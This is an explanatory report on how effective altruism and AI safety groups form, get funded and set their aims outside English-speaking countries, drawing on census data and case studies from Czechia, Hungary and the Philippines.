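# Building effective altruism and AI safety communities outside English-speaking countries: talent, funding and organisational limits

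## What these groups are and where they exist

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to do the most good with their money and careers. It took shape around 2010, mainly in Oxford and the San Francisco Bay Area. Most of its members' effort has gone to global poverty, farmed animals and threats to humanity's long-term future. AI safety is research, policy work and outreach aimed at preventing severe harm from advanced AI systems. Many people in AI safety have no connection to EA, but EA donors paid for much of the field's early growth, and the two still share funders, people and local groups.

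Local groups are one of the main ways newcomers get involved in effective altruism or AI safety. The people who run them, paid or unpaid, are called organisers. Their work, called community building, is to recruit, teach and connect people through groups, courses, events and advice. It is usually called field-building when the aim is to produce people and organisations for a single field, such as AI safety. Outside English-speaking countries, organisers use reading lists, job boards and grant forms that are still mostly in English.

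### What a group does in a month

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs conferences and courses and supports groups, defines a group loosely. Its census for *Growth and engagement in EA groups* (2023) included any group that held events, in person or online, to discuss or spread EA ideas. A group counted as active if it held at least one event every two months.

Most groups are organised around a university, a city or a country. According to CEA's guide for organisers, *Types of groups*, university groups recruit mainly students and are usually official student clubs, which gives them free rooms and a stall at the clubs fair but involves some paperwork. City groups hold regular meetings for people who live nearby. National groups have the most tasks: they maintain a website and mailing list, advise the organisers of city and university groups, coordinate translations, give career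 advice, answer journalists and sometimes help members donate tax-deductibly. CEA recommends keeping a national group separate from any city group, except in very small countries, so that people who join a national mailing list don't find that every event is in another city.

City and university groups overlap in practice. LEAN and Rethink Priorities (2019) found that students made up 40% of the members of the average city group. (LEAN was the Local Effective Altruism Network, a project that supported groups; Rethink Priorities is a research organisation.) As a rule of thumb, CEA later classified mixed groups as university groups if more than 67% of their members were students, as city groups if less than 34% were, and as hybrids if the share was in between.

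Groups in the 2022 census averaged two or three events a month, not counting one-to-one conversations. This average probably overstates how many events a typical group holds, because some organisers counted every weekly session of every reading circle as a separate event. The busiest group reported 210 events in six months, but would have reported 80 if it had counted differently. In 2019, half of groups held at least 15 events a year, and 15 a year is little more than one a month. An ordinary month therefore probably includes a discussion evening or a social, perhaps a talk, and a few conversations over coffee with people who are thinking about their careers.

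University groups often run an introductory fellowship, a course of several weeks in which a small group reads and discusses set texts with a facilitator. In 2022, 114 groups ran one, and 72% of those were at universities. City groups were the least likely to run one. CEA guessed that their organisers lacked the time, or that working people could not commit to eight weeks.

AI safety groups hold similar regular meetings but read different material. *In-person AI safety communities* (2026), a directory from the volunteer-supported project Alignment Ecosystem Development, lists a monthly *benkyōkai* (study group) in Tokyo, fortnightly discussions in Frankfurt and a weekly reading club in Finland. AI Safety Brazil holds monthly meetups and works with universities on AI safety and AI ethics. Singapore's group runs a coworking space. Small teams can also use a shared introductory course, which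 local groups in Europe and beyond run with their own members while AI Safety Collab handles applications and administration.

### Who pays and who helps

The Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) is the largest support body, with 66 staff at the end of 2025 and operating costs of $21.8 million that year (Centre for Effective Altruism, 2026). Since 2018, its Community Building Grants (CBG) programme has paid the staff of selected city and national groups. CBG is closed to new applicants, but other city and national groups can apply to the EA Infrastructure Fund (EAIF), a donor-supported fund for EA community projects (Centre for Effective Altruism, *Transitioning the Community Building Grants program*, 2026).

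EAIF is one of four funds that EA Funds runs, and EA Funds has been part of CEA since July 2025. Another, the Long-Term Future Fund, has paid for work on catastrophic risks, including risks from AI. CEA plans to relaunch that fund with a new name and scope.

Coefficient Giving, the large grantmaker called Open Philanthropy until 2025, funds several of these. It supplies money for CBG and gave $50 million for two years of work to Kairos (2026), a non-profit founded in 2024 that supports AI safety groups at universities. The year before that grant, Kairos took over Open Philanthropy's funding of student organisers in AI safety. An organiser who applies to both CBG and Kairos is therefore applying largely to the same source of money. CEA lists overdependence on a single funder as a risk to the movement and a reason to raise money elsewhere.

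Meta Charity Funders is a circle of private donors who give to organisations that recruit people or raise money for other charities, which is roughly what an EA group does. BlueDot Impact trains people through online courses in AI safety rather than funding groups.

### Counting the groups

Most of what is known about EA groups in aggregate comes from questionnaires filled in by organisers. LEAN and Rethink Priorities, with CEA's help, ran one in 2019. They contacted everyone their records suggested was organising a group and got 208 responses from 176 groups, up from 98 groups in 2017. Where several organisers of one group answered, one nominated person supplied its figures. Rethink Priorities and CEA ran another survey in 2020 and reached 222 groups in 50 countries, about 95% of those they knew of. Both surveys are old, but they were much more detailed than CEA's December 2022 census, which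 CEA had shortened to get more replies. The census reached 309 active groups in 56 countries and missed about 63 others.

| | 2019 | 2020 | 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups | 176 | 222 | 309 |
| Europe without the UK | not separate | 37% | not separate |
| UK | not separate | 12% | not separate |
| Europe with the UK | 50% | 49% | 39% |
| US and Canada | 27% | 29% | 30% (North America) |
| Australia and New Zealand | 9% | 7% | not stated |
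| Asia | 8% | within "rest of world" | 33 groups |
| Latin America | 3% | within "rest of world" | 5 groups (South America only) |
| Africa | 3% | within "rest of world" | 13 groups |
| Rest of world together | 14% | 15% | about a sixth |

Europe's apparent drop in 2022 may partly reflect a change in classification, because that year CEA put online, workplace and professional groups in a separate category instead of assigning them to a continent. Of the groups active in late 2022, 13 of the 33 in Asia, six of the 13 in Africa and two of the five in South America had started that year. CEA credited its University Group Accelerator Program, its online courses and the work of Spanish-speaking organisers. Yet the three continents' combined share (bottom row) changed little and was still only about a sixth of the total, because university groups were multiplying everywhere else too.

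The most common type of group also differed by region. In 2020 roughly 60% of groups in Britain, the United States and Canada were at universities. In continental Europe half were city groups and only 15% were university groups. In Africa, Asia and Latin America national or regional groups were the most common, making up between 40% and 65% of groups depending on the continent. This is likely because these places had few groups, and the first handful of people to organise in a country named their group after it. The same few volunteers may therefore have had to translate texts, answer journalists and set up events, without a university group to bring in new members each autumn.

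These numbers have three weaknesses as evidence of why groups fail. The questionnaires went only to groups that still existed, so a group that opened in 2016 and folded in 2018 does not appear in either the 2019 or the 2020 results. "Known" groups are those known to CEA, so a reading circle that runs in Vietnamese and never asks CEA for anything could easily go uncounted. Organisers also described their own groups to a body that might later fund them.

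Current totals are less precise. CEA recorded 362 active EA groups in January 2023 and expected fewer new ones that year, after the collapse of FTX, the cryptocurrency exchange whose founder had been one of the movement's biggest donors. *Meet people*, from the careers charity 80,000 Hours, mentions only "hundreds" of EA groups and a growing number for AI safety. At the end of 2025, the public list on the EA Forum's *All Groups* page included groups in Buea in Cameroon, Tehran, Freetown and Davao, but it lacked the national groups of the Netherlands, Japan, the Philippines and Brazil, so it is not a reliable count.

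*Bryce Robertson's Shortform* put the number of in-person AI safety communities worldwide at over 100 by late 2025. Growth since then has been quick at universities, where Kairos went from supporting 15 organisers a semester to more than 100. However, the push to found new groups began in America. The AI Safety Seeding Initiative, which Kairos funds, estimated in July 2026 that 37 of the top 100 US universities had a group, and set out to start groups at those without one. Its priority list is entirely American, which its founders attribute to limited capacity and their own knowledge of US campuses, though they accept leads from abroad.

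### Language, donors and distance

Groups outside the English-speaking world can face three difficulties, which writers tend to treat as one although a country can have any of them without the others. A group may work among people who do not read or argue comfortably in English. It may have few local donors able and willing to fund it. Or it may be far from the main centres, above all Oxford, London and the Bay Area, where the jobs, conferences and funders are.

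Dutch is the national language of the Netherlands, but most students read English easily, and London is about an hour away by air. EA Netherlands ranks the country fourth in the world by share of respondents to the movement's general survey, at 5.8%, and reports about 750 actively involved people, 16 local groups and two staff. These figures come from a summary of its application to renew a CBG grant, so it had reason to present itself favourably. CEA's census is consistent with them, however, showing that more new groups started in the Netherlands in 2022 than in any country except the United States. The Netherlands is rich, and EA Funds directs Dutch donors, along with British ones, to a separate giving page. The national group still sought its grant from CEA, which suggests that having many potential donors does not ensure local funding for community building.

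Japan is also rich, but it is far from London and San Francisco, and the language is a barrier. University life is mostly in Japanese, no neighbouring country shares the work of translation, and flights to either city take nine hours or more. Still, Tokyo has attracted some of the field. The Technical AI Safety Conference started there before its organisers expanded to Britain.

Universities in the Philippines teach largely in English, so language is the smallest of the three problems there, and a translated syllabus would do little for students. Local incomes are low by Dutch or Japanese standards. Distance also causes small difficulties, since a 4 p.m. call in London takes place around midnight in Manila, and Filipinos need a visa to attend a conference in Britain or the United States. CEA suspected that visa trouble was one reason why so many people at its conferences came from a few groups.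 Still, an organiser from EA Philippines, commenting on the 2019 results, described getting valuable advice from groups in Singapore, Toronto, Quebec and Norway within about a year of starting.

Language, income and distance are all barriers in Brazil to some degree. Most Brazilians do not work in English, and speaking Portuguese leaves organisers somewhat outside the Spanish-language network that links groups from Mexico to Argentina. Average incomes are middling, although some Brazilians are very wealthy. London is about eleven hours away by air, but São Paulo is only an hour or two ahead of New York, so a Brazilian can join an American online course in the evening without staying up all night.

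Surveys by LEAN and Rethink Priorities found that European and Asian groups scored best overall across a range of measures, which suggests that being outside the English-speaking centres is not decisive. The evidence for Asia is weak, because only about 14 of the 176 groups (8%) were Asian, and "Asia" includes places like Singapore and India where educated people use English daily. The evidence for Europe is stronger. Germany had the second-largest number of groups in 2019, while the United States had very few for its population. The 2020 data qualify this result without reversing it. British groups reached more people than continental ones, other things equal, but continental groups had a larger share of members who were more deeply involved.

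Funded staff may explain differences between groups that location alone does not. In 2022, the 13 groups with the most engaged members, by CEA's definition, all had funded organisers whose combined time equalled at least one full-time post. But CEA cautioned that these groups may have received funding because they were already doing well.

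## Agreeing on what the group is for

CEA compared groups by their engaged members. That measure suits a group that wants committed people, but it would miss most of the work of a group that raises money for malaria nets or campaigns for a new law. Organisers can choose from at least five aims, and an event that serves one well may do nothing for the others.

| Aim | What the group mostly runs | Who it needs | What counts as success |
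|---|---|---|---|
| Spread the ideas widely | Open introductory courses, advertising, media work | Curious newcomers | Newcomers who finish a course and later act on it |
| Find a few people for high-impact jobs, often abroad | Selective courses, career advice, help with conference applications | Students and professionals willing to change jobs or move | Job changes that the group made possible |
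| Raise donations | Workplace talks, pledge drives, help with tax rules | People with steady incomes | Money given, minus what donors would have given anyway |
| Influence national policy | Briefings and meetings with officials | A few people who know the ministries | A changed law, budget or vote |
| Build a local research field | Paper discussions, supervised projects, hackathons | Researchers, doctoral students and supervisors | Research by people in the country, and posts that pay them |

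The easiest numbers to collect are often the least useful. EA Netherlands estimates that between 89,000 and 267,000 Dutch people have heard of effective altruism, but well under 1% of them are actively involved. At its conference in December 2025, 57 people made giving pledges worth about $2.9 million over their lifetimes. EA Netherlands lowered that estimate to $436,000 after allowing for what the donors would have given anyway.

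Job changes are a better measure, but they are rare. In *The Three Pillars*, gergo (2026), an organiser who advises other groups, estimates that one to five of every 100 people who take an introductory course eventually move into EA or AI safety work. At that rate, one to four of the 87 people who completed the Dutch course in 2025 would make such a move. A well-run group with 20 graduates a year could still wait years for its first job change.

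### Wide or narrow

Some people in the movement, including Kaleem (2023) in *An Elephant in the Community Building room*, doubt that groups far from the main centres are worth funding at all. Kaleem grew up in South Africa, moved to the United States for university, organised groups there and did contract work for CEA.

Kaleem described two strategies. Under "Global EA", organisers spread the ideas as widely as they can, because motivated and talented people could be anywhere. Funders would pay for groups in countries that are not major centres of power, and at universities outside the world's top 100 or 200. Under "Narrow EA", organisers look for the small number of people with the most influence or potential and try to persuade them to use it well. Kaleem once believed in the first strategy but came to prefer the second. The disagreement is over how organisers should spend limited time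 and money, not over whether anyone, anywhere, can do good with EA ideas.

Part of Kaleem's case was that bringing someone from South Africa or India to a conference in Britain or the United States often costs about four times as much as bringing a local, and visas add to that. Organisers in Britain and the United States were also nowhere near running out of recruits. Kaleem thought that as money moved towards AI and biosecurity (work to prevent and prepare for pandemics), people from countries with less developed research would find it harder to contribute cost-effectively. Kaleem also suspected that the main funders had already chosen the narrow strategy but would not admit it for fear of seeming racist or elitist.

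The argument about travel costs is weak. One commenter, Linch, estimated that moving someone abroad costs perhaps $5,000 to $100,000 once, while that person might do useful work for a lifetime. Another, Yellow, asked why anyone should spend many expensive hours recruiting people if a new recruit isn't worth the price of a flight. The cost also arises mainly for groups that aim to send people to Britain or America. A group in India that finds staff for charities in India would pay for few flights.

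Kaleem's point about the supply of recruits is harder to answer, because a graduate from Boston might well do the same job. The commenter freedomandutility gave the best reply, which was to keep Oxford and Harvard first but fund Delhi or Nairobi before Durham or Edinburgh. This seems right, since the places at the top of the list already have groups and funders now have to decide where the next grant should go. The same commenter noted that much work on health, farmed animals and biosecurity needs people with local knowledge and influence. Another commenter, titotal, did not object to EA seeking power but worried about blind spots if everyone who gained it came from the same privileged background.

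Michael_PJ suggested that the narrow strategy looks better to people who expect advanced AI soon, and the wide one to people who expect it later. A community founded in Nigeria now could be a good investment if the country is a global power in 50 years, but that matters little to an organiser who thinks the next few years will decide everything.

Kaleem admitted to having little evidence, and there is only a bit more now. In 2026 Coefficient Giving held its first open call for organisations that help people into high-impact careers. Its most common grants went to EA-affiliated career advising and fellowship programmes in Sweden, France, Israel, Norway, Estonia and Poland. It judged these programmes by how many career changes they could bring about for the money. So at least one large funder, using a rather narrow measure, found groups outside Britain and America worth funding. But it relied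 on forecasts, and none of the six countries is poor. For global health work, a poorer country can be an advantage. *Request for Proposals* (Basnak and Capuano, 2026), which set out what Coefficient Giving wanted from the call, included career advice in countries where effective charities operate, with India as its example.

A group can also be selective about whom it recruits within its own country. In *Regional EA groups should incubate more* (2026), a full-time organiser at EA Switzerland argues that people have settled by age 25 whether they care about strangers and think in terms of cost-effectiveness, so groups should look for the few who do and stop trying to convert the rest. The organiser adds that half-interested members lower the level of discussion and may put off the most promising ones. The evidence is mostly friends of the organiser who heard about EA for years and never acted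 on it.

EA Netherlands took the opposite approach in 2025, paying for marketing, mainly on Instagram, and applications to its course roughly tripled or more. The share of participants who had never engaged with EA material rose from 41% to 64%, and participants' satisfaction stayed at 9 out of 10, but a score based on their willingness to recommend the course fell from +62 in 2024 to +38 in January 2026. The newcomers reported stronger intentions to donate and change careers than earlier participants had. That counts against the Swiss view, though nobody yet knows how many of them will follow through.

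### Policy work in small countries

Kaleem's narrow strategy would concentrate on the United States, Britain, the European Union and China. Two years earlier, in *Why scale is overrated* (2021), five members of EA Norway argued that most policy work should focus on the largest powers, but that the movement was neglecting small, well-governed countries such as the Nordics, Singapore, Switzerland and New Zealand.

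They argue first that a small country has few important policymakers and lobbyists, most of whom know one another, so an advocate who gets to know a handful may be able to reach them all. They also argue that the country's policies can spread to other governments, which political scientists call policy diffusion. Its government can try out a policy whose effects are uncertain, advocates elsewhere can point to it if it works, and the country's diplomats can promote it in international bodies.

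Readers raised several objections. The United States and China are more likely to copy their own states and provinces than to copy Norway. A policy that works in a rich, trusting and fairly uniform society may fail elsewhere. Copying is also slow, which matters to anyone worried about AI over the next decade or two. And Nordic civil servants are already capable and well funded, so it isn't obvious what a few EA members would add.

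The Norwegians conceded that their reasoning also supports work in individual American states, and that people focused on an urgent problem may do better to go straight to the countries that matter most for it. They defended testing policies in easy conditions first, because failure does the least harm there, and said that EA members could offer busy officials expertise they lack on neglected risks.

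The research they cite on imitation gives their argument little support, because it finds that poorer countries typically copy richer ones. That makes it plausible that Indonesia would learn from Norway, but gives little reason to think Washington would. Their case is stronger where influence doesn't depend on imitation. Norway's sovereign wealth fund, then worth $1.3 trillion, affects companies around the world through its investment rules. Small states also have seats in multilateral bodies, a point that impressed even Alex D, a commenter on Kaleem's essay who firmly favoured the narrow strategy.

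Their most widely useful point is about what they call the home turf advantage. Much of an advocate's value comes from contacts and an understanding of the local culture, so a Norwegian with friends in the ministries will probably achieve more in Oslo than as a newcomer in Washington. This applies in large and poor countries too. A Brazilian who improves a health budget helps Brazilians even if no other government notices.

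Organisers who choose lobbying and advocacy as their group's aim need to check who will fund this work. Coefficient Giving, Kairos and EAIF do not regard it as field-building, according to gergo, so a group cannot use their field-building grants for it.

### When the organisers want different things

Suppose three friends start a national group. One cares most about malaria, another about AI, and the third about getting a better national plan for pandemics. They take turns giving talks. An engineer enjoys the AI talk and asks what to do next, but the group can offer only next month's talk about malaria, so the engineer probably won't come back.

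In the 2020 survey of groups, organisers named lack of time as the biggest obstacle to helping members learn and take action. Lack of clear steps came second, ahead of lack of interest among members. About half rated their group one or two out of five for how well it served people who wanted to help by volunteering or in their spare time. Disagreement about the group's aim could be one reason the steps are unclear, since founders who have agreed on an aim can at least write down a next step. Having no AI safety jobs in the country could be another, and would leave the next step unclear even if every founder wanted the same thing.

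Groups that don't decide for themselves what they are for often let funders decide. The organiser at EA Switzerland said "we do what gets funded". Most projects this organiser knew of had started because another country had one or because a funder had a budget for it, and hardly anyone had first checked whether the region was a good place for the work. In 2026 Coefficient Giving awarded about $13 million to 28 career organisations, including some national EA groups, but it did not intend the money for general community building. A group that set out to spread ideas therefore has a good reason to describe itself as a career service, and may in time become one. As Basnak and Capuano explained, most of these grants would last one or two years and would not be renewable by default, so the group could soon have to adapt to another funder's wishes.

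Funders also change their minds. CEA deliberately gave growth a low priority in 2024, then in *Stewardship* (2025) made it the centre of its plan for the next two years. Some organisers, including those of EA Barcelona, have had to guess what their funder wanted.

In Latin America, local organisers and some people in the international community disagreed about what the organisers should work on. Sevilla (2022), in *A digression about area-specific work in LatAm*, complained that people in the international community had repeatedly discouraged two Spanish-speaking organisers from doing research in their own fields. The two wanted to combine research with community building in two specific cause areas. A grantmaker suggested that they translate key EA texts instead, although they had no expertise in translation and the community already had a translation project, and then put their application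 on hold. Other people advised them to move to one of the main EA centres. Yet Sevilla knew of people from outside the region who had been encouraged to run projects there despite lacking local knowledge or experience in the field.

The grantmaker did not reply publicly under the essay. When questioned, Sevilla said that the grantmaker had never called the two organisers unsuitable and may have thought they were taking on too much at once. The collapse of FTX a month earlier may also have played a part. Nick Laing, who works in Uganda, agreed that EA had badly undervalued local people with local knowledge, but pointed out that funders often turn down applications and that nobody could judge this one without seeing it. The case shows how a funder's preference can displace a group's own plan, but not that the funder was wrong about these two people.

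Less than three months later, Sevilla introduced a new team at Riesgos Catastróficos Globales ("global catastrophic risks"), according to the EA Forum's *Global outreach* list of posts. So work on specific causes in Spanish did attract people, whether or not that application succeeded.

### An EA group, an AI safety group, or one inside the other

Organisers who mainly care about AI have to decide whether to call themselves an EA group. Much of the evidence for a separate identity comes from American universities. *AI Safety Field Building vs. EA CB* (2023), by an organiser who helped set up the AI safety group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, reported that the university's AI safety programmes drew about five times as many applications as its EA programmes after similar publicity. About two dozen winners of international competitions and students with serious research experience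 took part in the AI programmes, but very few took part in the EA ones. Professors and graduate students were also keener on AI safety groups.

MIT has an unusually large number of students who want to work on AI, and the organiser assumed from the start that reducing AI risk is the best way to do good. Still, EA Switzerland had a similar experience. It tried both approaches and did better by recruiting for AI safety, and later for biosecurity, than by teaching general EA principles. A founder of a separate AI safety group at the University of Buenos Aires wrote in a comment on *AI Safety University Organizing* that a faculty member had sent emails vouching for the group and attended most of its sessions.

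High application numbers do not guarantee that people will stay in safety work. Several commenters on the MIT account knew of graduates who had trained in AI safety and then applied for, or taken, jobs making AI more capable. The organiser also acknowledged that a strong moral commitment may matter more to people's long-term plans than early enthusiasm for the subject. EA groups spend more time on that commitment. They also suit people who have not yet chosen a cause, and a member who loses confidence in AI safety can switch to global health without finding new friends.

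The EA name can also put people off. CEA counts EA's brand among the movement's biggest bottlenecks, largely because of FTX. *My disagreements with CEA's approach to stewarding EA* (2026), by a former member of CEA's groups team who later worked as a fund manager at EAIF, argues that FTX damaged trust and that better communications alone cannot repair it. If so, being open about its money and decisions would help a local group more than a new logo. Even so, the number of people taking part in CEA's programmes rose by 20–25% in 2025, according to CEA's *Building sustainable momentum*.

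Outside English-speaking countries, the damage may be smaller than organisers fear. Even by the higher Dutch estimate, only about 1.5% of the population has heard of EA, and the Netherlands has one of the movement's largest communities. Most students in Manila or São Paulo probably have no opinion of it. But a professor or journalist who searches for the name will soon form one, so the choice matters most to groups that need such people. *Branding AI Safety Groups*, a guide for organisers, warns that people put off by a group's image usually just stay away, and the organisers never find out. It also advises new organisers to copy an approach that has worked elsewhere and adjust it after getting feedback, because beginners tend to over-adjust to their local context.

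The two identities may be drawing closer. In *Effective altruism in the age of AGI*, MacAskill (2025) urged EA to help society through the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can), including by working on neglected questions such as the welfare of AI systems. A group that follows this advice will spend many of its meetings on AI, whatever it calls itself.

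In a country with only eight interested people, it makes more sense to start one group inside the other than to split them into two groups of four. EA Netherlands incubated a local AI safety group this way, and one of its volunteers went on to a policy fellowship and then a research job at a European organisation. The organiser at EA Switzerland recommends deciding at the start which projects will stay and which will leave. A project that will leave gets its own name, budget line and contacts with funders. The danger is that the parent group calls the project independent while still running its payroll and raising its money.

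### A worked statement of purpose

Karvonia is an invented country of six million people with its own language and two technical universities. EA Karvonia has one half-time paid organiser and three volunteers, who disagree about whether to prioritise malaria, AI or pandemics. They have agreed to help people find better jobs in any of these causes.

EA Karvonia's organisers expect 36 people to finish their first three courses. By gergo's estimate, that would eventually lead to two job changes at most, which is too few to judge the group by, so they count earlier steps as well. They also need a threshold for failure. Theirs is nine people, which is a guess, but they wrote it down before the first course began. EA Netherlands missed its target of 100 course completions in 2025 but had decided beforehand that 60–70% of a target would be a strong result, so it counted 87 as a success. It was stricter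 about its six events for outsiders, where it wanted at least a quarter of the audience to be new to EA, and concluded that only one had succeeded.

> From January 2027 to December 2028, EA Karvonia will help people in Karvonia move into jobs where they can do much more good, at home or abroad. Every spring and autumn, the organisers will run a course in Karvonian for 16 people, chosen from applicants who are final-year students or in the first ten years of their careers. Within two weeks of the last session, an organiser will meet each participant to agree on a single next step with a deadline, such as a job application or a short research project. Anyone may come to the monthly social. EA Karvonia does not lobby or raise donations, and it refers donors to an existing giving website. Members who want to work on policy can do so as a separate project with separate money. The AI safety reading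 group has its own name and budget, and will become independent once it has its own leader and a year's funding. If it has neither by December 2028, it will close. On 31 December 2028, the organisers will count the people from the first three courses who, within six months of finishing, started a relevant job, won a place on a training or research programme, or completed a project that an outside expert had reviewed. A person counts only if they tell an interviewer from outside the group that they would not have done it without EA Karvonia. If fewer than nine people count, the plan has failed, and the organisers will not lower that number to suit a grant application. They will publish the result, stop the course and ask members whether to choose another aim or close the group.

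## Starting a group: the first people and the first year

Groups start very small. The Czech group had about five members before its first conference, six people came to the first meetup in Hungary, and four people founded the group in the Philippines. Most of these people seem to have already known something about effective altruism from the internet or from contacts abroad. This is probably the usual pattern, since only about 5% of people in the movement say they first heard of it through a group. A new organiser's first job is therefore to find people nearby who have read about effective altruism or AI safety but don't yet know one another.

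### The first steps

A Facebook search for the city's name and "effective altruism" may turn up a few interested people, and established groups abroad may know of others. BlueDot Impact keeps a spreadsheet of people in each city who have said they want to work on AI safety, according to *AI Safety Hub Free Agency*, a proposal by the founder of an AI safety group in Lisbon. Publicity can also help. A 30-second item on national television explains EA badly, but it lets people who found the ideas on their own know that a group exists, according to CZEA's *Introducing Czech Association for Effective Altruism*.

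The founders who take charge mostly choose themselves, so the group's main decision is how evenly to share the work. CZEA came to think that ten volunteers who each give 10% of a working week get much less done than seven such volunteers and a coordinator who gives 30%. The total hours are the same, but the ten volunteers spend more of them keeping one another informed.

A course or reading group is a safer first activity than a social event. A new group in South Korea held a social that only the organisers attended. One of the Philippine founders said his group had waited a year, until it had 15 to 20 regulars, before holding its first social. He said that discussing set readings was generally worth more. In Hungary, the first introductory fellowship was for seven existing members. Four people then took a more advanced course, so the group had several well-read members before it began recruiting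 strangers.

Founders also need people abroad they can ask for help. Catherine Low of CEA spoke to the Hungarian founder about every six weeks. One Czech organiser went to an EA conference in Oxford and came home convinced that the group should do more research and less fundraising. CZEA recommends that central organisations prioritise organisers from new countries at such events, even though their groups have few results yet.

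### Czechia: a conference, then workshops

A local community of readers of LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, founded the Czech Association for Effective Altruism (CZEA) in the second half of 2016, with help from Radim Lacina in Oxford and Aleš Flídr of Harvard's EA group. Their first project was a conference in Prague with several well-known foreign speakers. More than 100 people came, and membership rose from about five to about 15. That was a small gain for so much work, but organising the conference also made the team stronger.

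They then looked for things that Czechs could do better or more cheaply than people in Oxford or San Francisco. A philosophy professor in Prague might earn as little as $18,000 a year, so raising donations made little sense. Research and events looked better, because skilled staff and venues were cheap.

Several plans failed. A service that measured charities' impact struggled to find customers because charities usually had no money for it. Charities also hoped to hear that their work was already effective, which gave the people measuring it a conflict of interest. A planned AI safety workshop had trouble finding an academic partner. The best result came from a contact made in Oxford with the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), an American organisation that teaches reasoning skills. CFAR agreed to teach a workshop in Prague in October 2017 if the Czech organisers did everything else. The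 workshop filled up so quickly that they added a second. At least seven participants were working on AI safety or moving towards it soon afterwards, though some of them may have been heading there anyway.

CZEA did this with almost no money for wages. Its second chairman, Jan Kleňha, worked about half time for almost no pay and left that October for a job at the Copenhagen Consensus, a think tank. CZEA says its biggest mistake in building the organisation was failing to secure enough funding. A private donation that resulted from the workshops let it pay for some staff time in 2018.

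*CZEA Strategy and "Ultimate" Report*, by Irena, Němcová and colleagues, lists the Czech group's past projects after four years, including a summer school on AI, the AI Safety Camp and Effective Thesis, which steers students towards useful dissertation topics. The group was still running in July 2026, when the movement's *Opportunities Board* advertised the group's residential summer programme in the village of Hostačov.

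### Hungary: an organiser on a salary

Gergő Gáspár, who writes online as gergo, founded EA Hungary. *Community Building from scratch* (gergo, 2023) describes how he met a few other people from Hungary at an online EA conference in June 2020. They held their first meetup that August and then, because of the pandemic, met online about once a month. He also volunteered as an analyst for SoGive, a charity that evaluates other charities. EA UK dates his organising to 2019, at a student group in Budapest, so he may have organised unpaid for longer than his own account suggests.

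In mid-September 2021 he started work on a half-time grant from EAIF, which soon grew to full time. He advertised the first course almost entirely in Facebook groups for students at his university. Of 26 applicants, 22 finished. Over the year he counted more than 100 applicants and 88 completions. The second figure is a little too high, because his term-by-term numbers come close to 88 only if they include ten people who did a four-day version and never took the second half.

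gergo also held about 110 calls, most of them about careers, and estimated that about 35 people went to conferences who otherwise would not have gone. That was 11 in Prague and 24 in Berlin, and some people may have gone to both. A colleague joined him about half time in July 2022. At the end of the year two members had pledged 10% of their income. Most of the others were students who were still learning about EA, and he said plainly that the group's impact so far lay in what they might do later.

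Gáspár founded AI Safety Hungary in 2022, handed over the running of EA Hungary by the end of 2024, and has since moved to London to direct EA UK. EA Hungary continued without him. *Growing together*, by EA Hungary and AI Safety Hungary, reports that at the end of 2024 the group had four part-time staff, whose combined hours came to slightly more than one full-time job. EA Hungary's *Operations Lead*, a job notice that closed in January 2026, advertised another part-time post. The two groups believe that most of their impact has come from helping a small number of very talented people into jobs and from starting or assisting international projects. If so, a count of 88 course completions is a poor measure of how much good the first year did.

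### The Philippines: four volunteers and $2,000

Kate Lupango started EA Philippines in September 2018 with a Facebook page. LEAN and Wanyi Zeng of EA Singapore put her in touch with organisers in other countries. One co-founder answered her post in a Facebook group for volunteers. Another, Tanya Quijano, had been to an event in London, and an organiser there introduced her to Lupango. The third, Brian Tan, found the page himself. The four first met in November and ran the group on top of their other work.

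They knew nobody else in Manila who was interested, so they held talks roughly once a month. Local offices of Oxfam and two research organisations, Innovations for Poverty Action and IDinsight, supplied speakers, and a coworking space gave them a discount on rooms. After they spent $21 on one Facebook advertisement, 37 people came to a talk on AI safety and other risks to humanity's survival.

The founders spent about $400 before they had a grant. CEA then gave them $2,400 for May to December 2019, of which they used $1,600. They held 15 events and reached 207 people for $2,000 in total. But an average event drew 20 people, only four of whom had come before. The four founders counted 19 people, including themselves, who had become more than casual followers.

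They also persuaded five students to start a chapter at Ateneo de Manila University. Sixty people signed up, but the chapter made little progress. Students there join many clubs without meaning to be active, and most of the founders had other commitments.

The founders planned half as many events for 2020, partly to avoid burning out. Substantial pay came later, with an $89,000 grant from EAIF in January 2022, which Longterm Wiki lists as *One year of 2.32 FTE salary split across five*. The group had difficulties with its leadership and funding from late 2023, but still held a one-day conference in Makati in September 2025, which *EA Summit* describes as open to newcomers. Tan went on to co-found WhiteBox Research, a Philippine organisation that trains people in AI safety.

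### When to start paying someone

The groups in Hungary, Czechia and the Philippines all started with volunteers. Hungary had paid staff 13 months after its first meetup, Czechia after somewhat more than a year, and the Philippines after more than three years. Hungary's organiser had run the group unpaid for at least a year before he was paid.

Paying organisers seems mainly to give them more time to talk with people individually. Gáspár held about 110 calls in his first paid year, while the Filipino volunteers managed 22 one-to-one conversations in 2019. The volunteers drew plenty of people to talks but had little time to follow up with the few who were keen.

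That attention is expensive. AI Safety Hungary's *Operations Lead*, another job notice from January 2026, offered $12 to $26 an hour, or roughly $25,000 to $54,000 for a full-time year. Even the lower figure is more than 12 times what EA Philippines spent in its first year. Whether the extra money was worth it depends on what the Hungarian students have done since, but nobody has followed both groups' early members closely enough to compare them.

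Staying unpaid also causes problems, which tend to appear after about a year. The Czech group lost its half-time chairman, and the Filipino group cut back its plans. It makes sense to begin with volunteers, run one course, and then apply for money to pay the person who ran it well. By then the organisers know whether anyone wants the course, and a funder has a completed course to judge. gergo wasn't sure how much experience a founder needs to get a grant, but assumed that funders want some.

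Founders starting now may have to work unpaid for longer. EA Infrastructure Fund's *September-December 2021* reports that EAIF accepted 78.5% of applications in the months when Gáspár's paid work began. That rate was unusually high even then, which the fund attributed mostly to many applications from university groups. Organisers in Barcelona, who lost their EAIF grant at the end of 2025, think the standard for new and renewed grants has risen substantially.

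### Locals, returnees and foreigners

Local founders have contacts that a foreigner would usually lack. Quijano had been head executive assistant at the Philippine social welfare department, so she knew people in government and in charities. She had also seen an established group first-hand when she visited an event in London. The Czechs likewise combined local knowledge with experience from abroad, by having people at home work with helpers in Oxford and at Harvard.

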